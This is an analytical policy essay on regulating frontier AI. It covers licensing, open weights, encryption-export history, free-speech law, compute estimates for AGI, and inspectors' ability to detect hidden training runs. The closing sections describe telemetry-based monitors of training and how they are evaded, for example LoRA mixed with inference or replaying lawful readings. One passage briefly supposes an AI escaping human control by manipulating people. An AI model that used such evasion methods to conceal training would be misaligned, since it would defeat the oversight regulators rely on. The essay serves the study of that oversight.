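Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Noble and McSherry (2026) argue in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* that the Pentagon violated the First Amendment by acting against Anthropic to punish it. The EFF and its allies made this argument in a court brief, so it is one side's case, not a court's finding. Still, a licensing system would make it easy for a government to retaliate against an AI company, because it could refuse a licence without a trial.

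Leaving AI unregulated would concentrate power too. A company that built superintelligence first might gain more influence than any licensing office has, and voters could not remove its managers. Defenders of Plan A say this is why people who fear concentrated power should prefer the plan. But a badly designed licence could give the same superintelligence to one favoured company and make it illegal for anyone to compete.

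*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts some export controls and customer checks, but argues that controls become more dangerous as they become more severe, and that drastic measures can themselves lead to catastrophe. This is a good argument for numerical limits, published reasons, appeals to a court and powers that expire. It is an argument against all restriction only for someone who thinks governments are more dangerous than the AI they would restrict.

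### What people lose without open models

Restrictions can also remove things that make AI safer. In August 2026 technology companies circulated a letter defending open-weight models (Microsoft, 2026). They argue that closing a model does not by itself make it safe, since attackers can still breach it and it can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They also argue that if society relies on a few closed models, each one is a single point of failure, and that open weights let many researchers look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards.

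ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* counted 77 signatories, including the chip designer AMD. OpenAI and Google signed after the first version, while Anthropic and Amazon did not sign. Some signatories have money at stake, since customers need chips to run open models.

The companies compare open models to open-source software, which is often secure because so many people can inspect it. But when someone finds a flaw in a web browser, its developers publish a corrected version that users have every reason to install. If a published model is found to help design pathogens, someone who wants a pathogen will keep using that model even if the developer publishes a safer one. Open weights help defenders find such problems, but they can't withdraw a model that others have already downloaded. A government could get part of the benefit of outside inspection by requiring developers to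 let independent researchers test closed models, though it would have to choose the researchers.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a different case, based on how few countries can train a leading model or even rent the hardware locally. It cites a survey that found public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which companies rent out computing, in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. The United States and China together had 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52. A hospital in a country without such a region must often choose between a small open model on a conventional server and a foreign company's hosted model, which would mean sending patients' data abroad.

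Gomes expects that if governments cut off open models without offering a substitute, users will turn to informal copies, foreign providers and other places where nobody can inspect what they do. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. This shows that people ignore bans on convenient software, but not that restricting a dangerous model would increase the danger, because most of those employees presumably wanted help with ordinary work and would have been content with an approved tool.

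Gomes also argues that people can tamper with a model's safety training even when its weights are restricted. In an experiment he cites, researchers undermined the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples through the company's own service, for less than $0.20. The provider of a closed model can, however, screen the examples or stop offering the service.

He would therefore put the controls in hardware and leave most weights free to circulate. His starting rules are modest:

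- Chips would keep a signed record of any training run above a set size, without blocking it.
- The most capable models would run only as registered copies on hardware that can prove what it is running.
- Chips would check in periodically, and one that missed its check would lose some capabilities but keep working.

Regional bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur could verify compliance, so that poorer countries did not depend on Washington to do it.

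The plan addresses the complaint about access better than the complaint about control. Doctorow would see a chip that has to check in as a computer controlled by an outsider. The rule about registered copies also removes some of the openness that Gomes defends, because a developer cannot let anyone copy ordinary weights and also ensure that only registered copies run. Until new chips replaced the old ones, a government that followed Gomes's advice would have neither limits on access nor hardware controls for much of the world's computing. Gomes replies that rules on new chips can be useful without covering everything, and compares them to the phase-out of leaded petrol. Partial coverage helps with pollution because each car that changes fuel reduces it a little, but it helps less with a model that does great harm if even one group runs it.

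### The encryption export fight

The United States has tried before to stop software from spreading. In the early 1990s it listed strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Officials feared losing the ability to read foreign communications.

In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a printed book. Americans could not legally send the program abroad as a file, but the export rules did not stop books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of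 a later version and rebuilt the program.

Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court. As a student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, and officials told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence before publishing the program online. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that code is speech protected by the First Amendment. That November, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled that the limits on publication were unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. According to SAN, the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and the case ended without a final appellate ruling.

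Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code, but needed a licence to put the same code on a website. A district judge upheld the rule because encryption code is mainly functional. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also said the government could consider what the code does when deciding how far to regulate it.

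By then the Commerce Department had largely given way. From January 2000 people could publish encryption source code online without a licence, as long as they told the government where it was.

No appeals court left a lasting decision striking down U.S. export controls on encryption, though opponents of AI restrictions often treat this history as a victory in court. The controls became hard to defend because foreigners already had good encryption and American companies wanted to sell it. Restrictions on open-weight models would face the same pressures, since Chinese developers publish capable models and American businesses use them.

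Keeping model weights secret can delay others in a way that encryption controls could not. A competent programmer can write an encryption program from a description of the method, so others could reproduce PGP as soon as anyone explained it. But someone who understands exactly how Claude Mythos 5 works would still need a vast training run to reproduce it. A ban on publishing training methods has no such advantage and is much more like the encryption rules.

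### Published information and free speech

American export rules generally exclude information and software that anyone can obtain freely, so a professor who publishes a paper does not need a licence for each foreign reader. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 likewise exempted published weights. Oddly, this meant a company could need a licence to send secret weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for the whole world. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, compares this to restricting access to a factory while posting the blueprints online, and doubts that anyone can close the gap.

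The government wrote the exclusion for published software, and in the 1990s it made an exception to it for encryption. It could try to do the same for weights, but it is less clear whether the First Amendment would allow that.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are unlike source code because they work mainly as instructions for machines, while people use source code to express ideas to each other. A programmer could read the PGP book, for example, and learn how the software worked. The 35 GB of weights in a compressed 70-billion-parameter model would fill about 23 million pages, at 3,000 characters a page, and nobody could learn much by reading them.

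Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects AI outputs because Americans have a right to receive information from any source, and because companies make editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that language models are themselves close to pure speech. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot's opinion may be one that neither its maker nor its user holds, so it is hard to call it a message from one person to another. It accepts, however, that some AI laws could violate the First Amendment.

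Even if weights are speech, a restriction could survive a First Amendment challenge. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. Preventing a biological attack is a stronger reason for a restriction than protecting films, but the government would need evidence that the particular weights were dangerous.

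Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes that Congress build speech protections into any licensing regime for weights without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. American law already has a model in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, prove that a film was unprotected, and get a prompt ruling from a court. Later cases added that officials must apply clear standards. A licensing regime for weights that followed these rules would be more likely to survive if courts eventually decided that weights are speech.

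These safeguards would also limit the arbitrary power that critics of licensing fear. But a regulator might need months to test a model, while a court might allow it only weeks, and the burden of proof would favour release when the evidence was unclear. Scher and colleagues want the opposite default because they think one mistake could be fatal.

Research bans face a bigger legal problem than limits on weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. Article VIII of the MIRI draft would forbid publishing or teaching certain methods, and publishing and teaching are close to the centre of what the amendment protects. Signing a treaty would not solve this, because American courts place the Constitution above treaties.

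Restricting chips raises fewer of these questions. Selling an H100 does not express an idea, and governments have long licensed the export of physical goods. Officials can also count chips without reading anyone's research. From the New World therefore considers hardware limits by far the easiest restriction to reconcile with individual rights, and objects mainly to the surveillance of engineers and researchers that software limits would require.

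That advantage shrinks as hardware rules become more specific. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, because it singled out the press. A cap on all large clusters looks like an ordinary rule about industrial equipment, but a rule requiring chips to block language model training while allowing weather forecasting looks more like Minnesota's tax. A court might treat it as a software rule. The Fourth Amendment also limits inspectors' searches of private premises.

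### Which objections count against which restrictions

Free-speech law counts mostly against software rules, especially a ban on research. The encryption precedent also counts mostly against software rules, because the government was trying to restrict something that people could copy or print. The loss of outside testing is mainly an argument against restricting open weights, since a limit on chip sales does not stop anyone from examining an existing model.

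Doctorow's objection is stronger against hardware rules than software rules, but only when the hardware rules govern how the chip itself works. It has little force against an export licence or a register of large clusters. Countries with few chips have a separate objection, that hardware limits could make their shortage permanent. Chip limits also burden buyers who have no interest in building AI.

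Under both kinds of restriction, officials could use licensing arbitrarily or to retaliate, whether they are approving data centres or models. Both restrictions also tend to expand. If dangerous training comes to need fewer chips, a hardware limit must cover smaller machines. If a government began by regulating hosting companies and then wanted to stop private copies, it would end up asking for computers that monitor their owners, as Doctorow described.

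## How much hardware does dangerous AI need?

A limit on hardware works only while dangerous AI needs more hardware than people can easily get. The MIRI draft treaty leaves clusters with less capacity than 16 H100s unmonitored. That is sensible if 16 chips are far too few to do anything dangerous, but the limit achieves very little if one gaming card is enough.

The amounts of hardware needed to discover a training method, train a model with it, and run the finished model can differ enormously. Reflection's Beam, for example, runs on four chips but took thousands to train. So an estimate that AGI could run on a home computer does not imply that anyone could train it there, or work out how to train it.

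### Running a human-level AI

The most detailed low estimate is in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), where the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a gaming PC with one NVIDIA RTX 4090 card could run human-level AGI at human speed. The AGI would have to do original science at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. But the estimate is for three years after the method became widely known, when people would have had time to make it efficient.

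Byrnes starts from the human brain, because whatever a brain computes must be enough for human-level intelligence. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals per second. Byrnes builds on a report about the brain's computing power by Joe Carlsmith, who allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. Byrnes thinks 1 is enough, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, slightly more than the 8.3 × 10¹³ that an RTX 4090 graphics card can do.

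Byrnes considers this generous. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes far longer. He expects a similar saving in computation from programming the brain's methods directly instead of simulating its neurons. He guesses a factor of 100 but doesn't justify the number.

Byrnes's case on memory is weaker. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 GB of useful information, which the card could read a hundred times a second. In 2024 he raised that limit to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes kept his overall estimate, but 100 GB would not fit in the card's 24 GB of memory. If the true figure is near 100 GB, the AGI would need several cards or would run more slowly.

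A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that the brain's activity is sparse, with few synapses active at any moment, while a graphics card reaches its full speed only on dense tables of numbers. A card might therefore do much less useful work than its rating suggests. Byrnes thinks that if he is badly wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with sheer scale.

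Other estimates are much higher. The inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied the brain's 10¹⁴ connections by 200 calculations per second each, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast of 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that AGI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second five years after its first demonstration. *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) assumed that scale is all AGI needs and discussed models with 10 to 100 trillion parameters, while stressing how uncertain the required scale was. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of such a model would fill the memory of 63 to 625 H100s.

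Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has suggested a far lower figure than Byrnes. In a conversation in late 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him how much less hardware AGI would need with better software. Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995. He gave no calculation, and said that getting close to that might take a hundred or a thousand years.

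*Is it possible to prevent AGI?* cites the 1995 computer as evidence that machines capable of AGI are already everywhere, but omits that Yudkowsky was describing where progress might end after centuries. His claim therefore provides little evidence about what people could do during a treaty that lasts a few decades. He also rejects the comparison with brains that Byrnes relies on, because he thinks brains and computers turn resources into thought too differently for anyone to infer the needs of one from the other.

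Josh Cogliati, who wrote that essay, also considers how small a computer must be to be safe in *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* He reasons that an AI trying to escape human control would need either fluent language to manipulate people or a good simulation to manipulate its surroundings. A Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer with 64 KiB of memory, doesn't have room for either. A vocabulary of 20,000 words would not fit without compression, and neither would the start and end states of a simulation of a cube ten points wide, which need about 72,000 bytes.

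Cogliati thinks a Cray-1, a 1970s supercomputer with 8 MiB of memory, is probably safe too, because programmers have had that much computing power for decades without producing AGI. But for most of that time they had few of today's methods, so there may be a way to build AGI on such hardware that nobody has found.

He counts IBM's 2011 Watson computer, which ran at 80 trillion FLOP per second, as dangerous hardware, but his argument contains a large error. He says that Google trained its language model LaMDA at 123 trillion FLOP per second for 57.7 days, so Watson could have done it in under a year. But that figure is the speed of only one of the 1,024 chips Google used, so Watson would have needed more than a century. At the speed he gives, a model with LaMDA's 137 billion parameters could have processed only about 750 million tokens in 57.7 days, which is implausibly few.

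Cogliati (2025) later proposed limiting consumer computers to 512 KiB of memory, too little to hold a typical phone photograph, and 10 million FLOP per second. People who accept a licence restricting what they run would be allowed 1 GiB and 1 billion FLOP per second.

| Estimate or limit | FLOP per second | H100s at full 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cogliati's limit for consumer computers | 10⁷ | One hundred-millionth |
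| Byrnes's estimate for AGI | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 |
| MIRI draft's limit for unmonitored clusters | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 16 |
| Kurzweil's estimate for the brain | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 20 |
| Metaculus forecast for AGI | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 300 |

A cluster just under the MIRI limit could run about 160 human-level AGIs at once if Byrnes is right, but only one, at about a twentieth of the required speed, if the Metaculus forecasters are right. But a medium-sized company could afford even 300 H100s, so none of these estimates suggests that running one AGI would take a frontier-scale data centre.

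Hardware alone is not enough to produce dangerous AI. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s. By Byrnes's figures they now do, but nobody is yet running an AI with John von Neumann's abilities on a gaming graphics card.

### Training one

Developers of the leading models still need enormous amounts of compute for training. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and in 2025 they described both as near the frontier. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, almost ten times as much as DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish these figures for their best models, but all the public evidence indicates that frontier training takes thousands of chips. Nobody is known to have trained a leading general-purpose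 model on 16 chips.

People learn with far less computation than AI does. Byrnes points out that raising a child into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of that engineer's work. For AI, he cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, that training could take several hundred million times as much computation as a year of work.

The training estimate depends heavily on the ratio chosen. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a year of thinking takes about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training at the human ratio would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in about four months. That is well below the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the MIRI draft bans training. The training run would still need approval, but the cluster could be small enough to escape monitoring. With a ratio of 300 million, training would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 25,000 times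 as much as the largest Llama 3 model took.

Every language model so far has needed far more data than a person, which supports the higher figure for anything built with current methods. The brain shows that more efficient learning is possible, but it may not show that an efficient method can be found with little computation. Some researchers think much of the brain's efficiency comes from evolution, which tuned its learning methods over millions of lifetimes. In that case, counting only 20 years of childhood greatly understates the computation needed. Byrnes mostly rejects this and expects that a small team could find the necessary settings by trial and error.

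He also doubts that the ratio matters much for policy. Even if only a few closely monitored companies could train an AGI, he expects its weights to end up on the dark web eventually, and other people could then adapt the model with much less compute. The situation would still be worse if training took little compute, because a government would then also have to worry about people who had never obtained a leaked model.

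### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute a newer method needs to get the same result. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used results from hundreds of language models to fit an equation that predicts a model's error from its size, training data and date. The effect of the date captures improvements in methods. They found that the compute needed for a given result halves about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 each year (range 1.8 to 6.3), often rounded to 3.

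Image recognition has improved at a similar pace. An earlier study found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, argue that measuring against such an easy target understates progress. They estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every nine months, though their interval runs from under four months to more than two years.

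These studies measure narrow results, such as how well a model predicts text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure capability more broadly. Most benchmarks are useful only for a short time, since early models fail nearly everything and later ones get nearly everything right. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

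score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability on that benchmark, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the same tests, a computer can find the values that best fit all the scores, and put GPT-4 and GPT-5 on one scale even if they share few benchmarks.

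On this scale, Ho and Denain's team found faster efficiency gains than earlier studies. Their central estimate is about 6 times a year, but the range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. They also treat capability as a single number, although they found that Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and Google's did better than predicted on one that uses images.

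MIRI published a still higher estimate in December 2025, of 16 to 60 times a year. It covers the compute that later developers need to match what an earlier developer has already achieved. Catching up could well be easier than leading, since latecomers know that the goal is possible and can train on the outputs of stronger models. A secret project under a treaty would be in the same position, at least until it caught up with the best existing models.

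Suppose the law bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and someone can hide a run of 10²² FLOP. Today the hidden run would produce a much weaker model than a run at the legal limit. But if better methods make training g times as efficient each year, a run of 10²² FLOP will match today's 10²⁴ FLOP run after log 100 ÷ log g years.

| Yearly gain | Years until 10²² FLOP matches today's 10²⁴ | Years until 10²² FLOP matches today's 10²⁶ |
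|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16× | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Sixteen H100s can complete a run of 10²² FLOP in 18 days. Counting from December 2026, a run of that size would match today's 10²⁴ FLOP runs in early 2031 at the slowest of these rates of improvement, and in early 2028 at the fastest. With a sixfold improvement each year, it would match them in mid-2029, before chips with built-in controls could replace the existing ones even on the optimistic schedule.

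A regulator could respond by lowering the limits. To keep pace with a threefold gain each year, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to 0.16 in 4.2 years. That is about the speed of two RTX 4090s, so the treaty would cover some powerful home computers.

These rates come from a period in which researchers published freely and the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold each year. Under a treaty that restricted both, methods would probably improve more slowly, so the table may be too pessimistic. It would be too optimistic if somebody found an entirely new approach. Yudkowsky accepted that if AGI were as manageable as nuclear weapons, governments that controlled all AI training chips could keep it locked up for seven years while software became 44 times more efficient. Everyone would know at what points such an AGI became dangerous, and nobody would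 be tempted to make it more powerful. He does not expect real AGI to be like that. He also worried about a change as large as the rise of deep learning, after which governments would have to lock down individual graphics cards. Ngo did not expect another such change.

Byrnes argues that an AI that can design and release a pandemic is dangerous even if a company owns a smarter one, because the company may do nothing useful about it. He compares this with risky research on viruses, which many intelligent people and powerful institutions have failed to stop. He therefore disagrees with people who think falling hardware requirements matter less than who is ahead, because large companies can use the same improvements to build much stronger AI for defence. On his view, a hardware rule has to keep ordinary people from getting dangerous AI at all, which becomes harder every year.

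### Do better methods need large experiments?

Supporters of a chip limit can reply that it also slows the research that would undermine it. If finding better algorithms requires large experiments, a cap on compute slows progress on algorithms as well as models, and the dates in the table should be later.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, provide the best evidence for this. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had implied that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach's team took a small modern transformer and replaced its components with older versions, one at a time. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the innovations they tested, combined with estimates for others, accounted for an efficiency gain of less than 100 times at small scale.

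They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the main language networks before transformers, at a range of sizes. The transformers' advantage grew with scale. Transformers needed about 8 times less compute than LSTMs to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to a typical 2023 budget gave a 352-fold advantage. With a better rule for balancing a model's size against its data, and several smaller improvements, they could explain a total gain of about 3,400-fold at that budget. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same decade might have been only 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in hardware.

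Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal limits, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Some good methods might look useless in small experiments, so researchers without large clusters would never discover them.

This supports a cap less than it seems to. The 2023 compute budget in their calculation is 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, almost exactly the size of run that someone could hide under the MIRI draft, so someone working at that scale already gets the large gains. The transformer was also about 77 times more efficient than an LSTM at 2017 budgets, so its inventors did not need a modern data centre to see that it worked. A future method that helped only above 10²⁴ FLOP would be hard to discover under a cap, and it would be useless to people who could not exceed the cap.

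The largest network that Gundlach's team trained had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023.

Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 36 innovations behind the pretraining of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute researchers used to develop each. A limit of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of them. Barnett concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which helps explain why the MIRI draft, which he co-wrote, restricts research as well as chips.

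The two studies are compatible. Barnett counts innovations, while Gundlach and colleagues find that a few innovations account for most of the gain. A cap that blocked half of the innovations might therefore block almost none of the progress or nearly all of it, depending on whether the blocked half included the next innovation as important as the transformer.

Byrnes adds that far more people experiment on small clusters than on large ones. A university group that found a very different method would probably develop it on the machines it already had. AI could also do more of the search for new methods. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) describes a "software feedback loop", in which AI develops better AI software, which then helps develop still better software. A cap would slow this loop to the extent that the AI systems doing the research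 needed chips to run on and to use for experiments, but the loop would not require anyone to manufacture more chips.

### Using more compute to answer

Developers can also improve results by using more compute for inference. A reasoning model may produce many thousands of tokens working through a problem before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved results as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though reasoning models cost substantially more to run.

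Reasoning weakens a limit on training FLOP. If the estimate holds at smaller scales, reasoning would let a hidden run of 10²² FLOP match an older model trained with 10²³. The remaining gap to 10²⁴ would be tenfold instead of a hundredfold. If better methods cut the training compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, they would close that gap in 2.1 years instead of 4.2. But part of the gain from reasoning comes from further training, which the draft caps separately, and the most capable models at 10²⁴ already use reasoning.

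How much a limit on chips would help depends on how the AI would do harm. Suppose a task takes Beam 100 million tokens. At the speed Reflection measured, one session would need 23 days to finish it, while the 64 sessions that four chips can serve at once could finish it in under nine hours if they could divide the work. Someone planning a single attack may be willing to wait three weeks, but running 10,000 hacking sessions at once would take more than 600 such chips, which would be hard to hide.

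Heavy inference therefore makes chip limits more useful against large or urgent operations, but they still do little to stop a patient person with one machine. Heavy inference also makes it riskier to exempt large data centres for only running finished models.

### A cap that permits only unsafe AGI

Cogliati raises a different problem, that a hardware cap could be dangerous if it were too low for an ethical AGI but high enough for an unethical one. In *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, he supposes that any AGI needs some minimum amount of hardware, and that an ethical AGI, meaning one that can choose actions that do not harm others, needs more because it has more to work out. For example, before using some material it must consider whether anyone else is using it, while an unethical AGI can take whatever it can reach.

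If a government set its limit between the two minimums, someone could still build an AGI, but not an ethical one. Raising the limit would then make the world safer in one respect, because an ethical AGI would become possible. Nobody knows where either minimum lies, so a government that lowered its limit as a precaution could accidentally set it between them. Cogliati accepts that there would be no gap between the minimums if every AGI worked out ethics more or less automatically, or if ethics needed no extra hardware.

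Some current safeguards need extra hardware. Anthropic, for instance, runs additional classifiers alongside Fable 5, and someone short of chips would be tempted to leave them out. But a developer can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, which does not make the model larger.

One commenter replied that an AGI produced more or less at random has almost no chance of being ethical, so a limit high enough to permit superintelligence is fatal wherever the second minimum lies. Cogliati agreed that the gap does not matter if survival is practically impossible, but he thinks it does matter if the chance of surviving is, say, 10%, because a limit inside the gap would reduce that chance to zero.

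Cogliati's own example shows that a lower limit increases the risk only in a narrow range of cases. Suppose that under a high limit there is a 50% chance that someone builds an AGI, and a 10% chance of surviving it. The total risk of catastrophe is 45%. Under a lower limit inside the gap, every AGI is fatal, so the risk equals the chance that someone builds one. The lower limit is worse only if that chance stays above 45%. Cogliati concedes that more compute makes AGI more likely, so a substantially lower limit would probably bring the chance below 45%.

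A second commenter argued that an ethical AGI will require less hardware as researchers learn how to make one. Today it might require a thousand times the minimum for any AGI, but only twice the minimum once researchers better understand what happens inside neural networks. A cap that gave them time for this work could be worthwhile even if it excluded ethical AGI at first. Cogliati answered that he meant the physical minimum with the best possible technology, which never changes. But a government has to choose a limit for the methods people actually have, so the commenter's version of the requirement, which changes as methods improve, is more useful.

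### What would settle the question

Running a human-level AI on one gaming card would show that one card is enough, but failed attempts cannot show that it is too little, since a better method might succeed later. To prove that a computer is too small, researchers would need a theory of how much computation general intelligence requires, and no such theory exists. Cogliati contrasts this with nuclear engineering, which has an established field for calculating how much uranium people can safely keep together.

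Cogliati suggests some experiments that would be safe to run, such as finding the smallest computer that can play chess or Go at expert level. Byrnes estimates that a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play superhuman chess, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses, so chess evidently needs little hardware by biological standards. Science may need much more, so the results of such an experiment would be easy to measure but hard to apply. Cogliati also suggests a test closer to invention, in which an AI is given the rules of an unfamiliar simulated world to see how much hardware it needs to design a machine there that can compute and copy itself.

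It would be more useful for policy to measure the erosion directly. Each year, an independent laboratory could train the best model it can with 10²² FLOP, test it on tasks related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and compare it with older models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP or more. It should train versions with and without data produced by stronger models, because a secret project might not have access to those models. After three or four years, the results should be enough to distinguish a threefold yearly gain from a 16-fold or 60-fold one.

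A second experiment could test whether research depends on large clusters. Funders could give several teams 16 H100s each and pay them to find more efficient training methods, then have a company with a large cluster check which methods still help at 10²⁴ FLOP. If the small teams repeatedly found methods that worked at both scales, a chip cap would not slow research enough to stay effective for long. Supporters of the MIRI draft would have a reason to object to the experiment, because it would pay people to do research that the draft would ban.

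## Can an inspector tell what a computer is running?

An inspector can enforce a limit on chips by counting them. To enforce a limit on training runs or models, the inspector also has to recognise a forbidden program on a machine that may be running lawful ones. The MIRI draft treaty depends on inspectors being able to do this, because it bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but lets the same chips run existing models.

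### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, seems to make the inspector's task hopeless. It covers any property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack, such as printing the weights of a forbidden model. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

A program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and train a forbidden model and print the weights only if it finds one. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number, but nobody has proved it. An inspector who could always tell whether a program like this would ever print the weights could settle Goldbach's conjecture. A cheat could also replace the number search with any other calculation, so the inspector would need a way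 to tell whether any given calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that.

The theorem gives some support to Doctorow's claim that nobody can build a computer that runs every program except one. But it applies only to a checker that must be right about every possible program. An inspector can instead allow only programs on a list of those already examined. This works well for a data centre that serves three known models, but badly for a home computer, because approving a web browser or spreadsheet also allows the many unexamined programs it can run.

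Treaty inspectors also need to establish only what a cluster did last month, not everything a program might ever do. With the owner's code and data, they can check that by running the program again. The theorem rules out a perfect test, but it doesn't rule out one that is right 98% of the time about the programs people actually run.

### What training looks like from outside

Unlike inference, training needs a backward pass and an update of the weights. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power dips briefly. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all compute at the same time and then exchange results, which makes the site's power rise and fall about once a second. Inference usually produces no such rhythm, because users' requests arrive irregularly. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres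 in which training peaked at about 97% of the rated power and inference at about 79%.

Network traffic between the chips is another clue. Ansari describes a classifier that used power, network traffic and chip activity to identify training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, though nobody was trying to fool it. In April 2026 Ansari knew of no systematic test against people who disguised their work and no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power, but researchers have since published both.

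In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect training from nine readings that NVIDIA chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including training, inference, scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of training and raised false alarms on 3.06% of other work.

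They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the classifier. They tested it on each of 20 families of disguise after training it only on the other 19. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but detection fell below 90% for five families and to about 43% for the hardest disguise. In this disguise, the developer trains only a small set of added weights, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and mixes the training with ordinary inference.

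A customer who rents a chip cannot easily change these readings, so a cloud company can rely on them. They are not reliable for a government inspecting the cloud company, because the company controls the software that reports them and could replay last week's readings from a lawful job while running a forbidden one.

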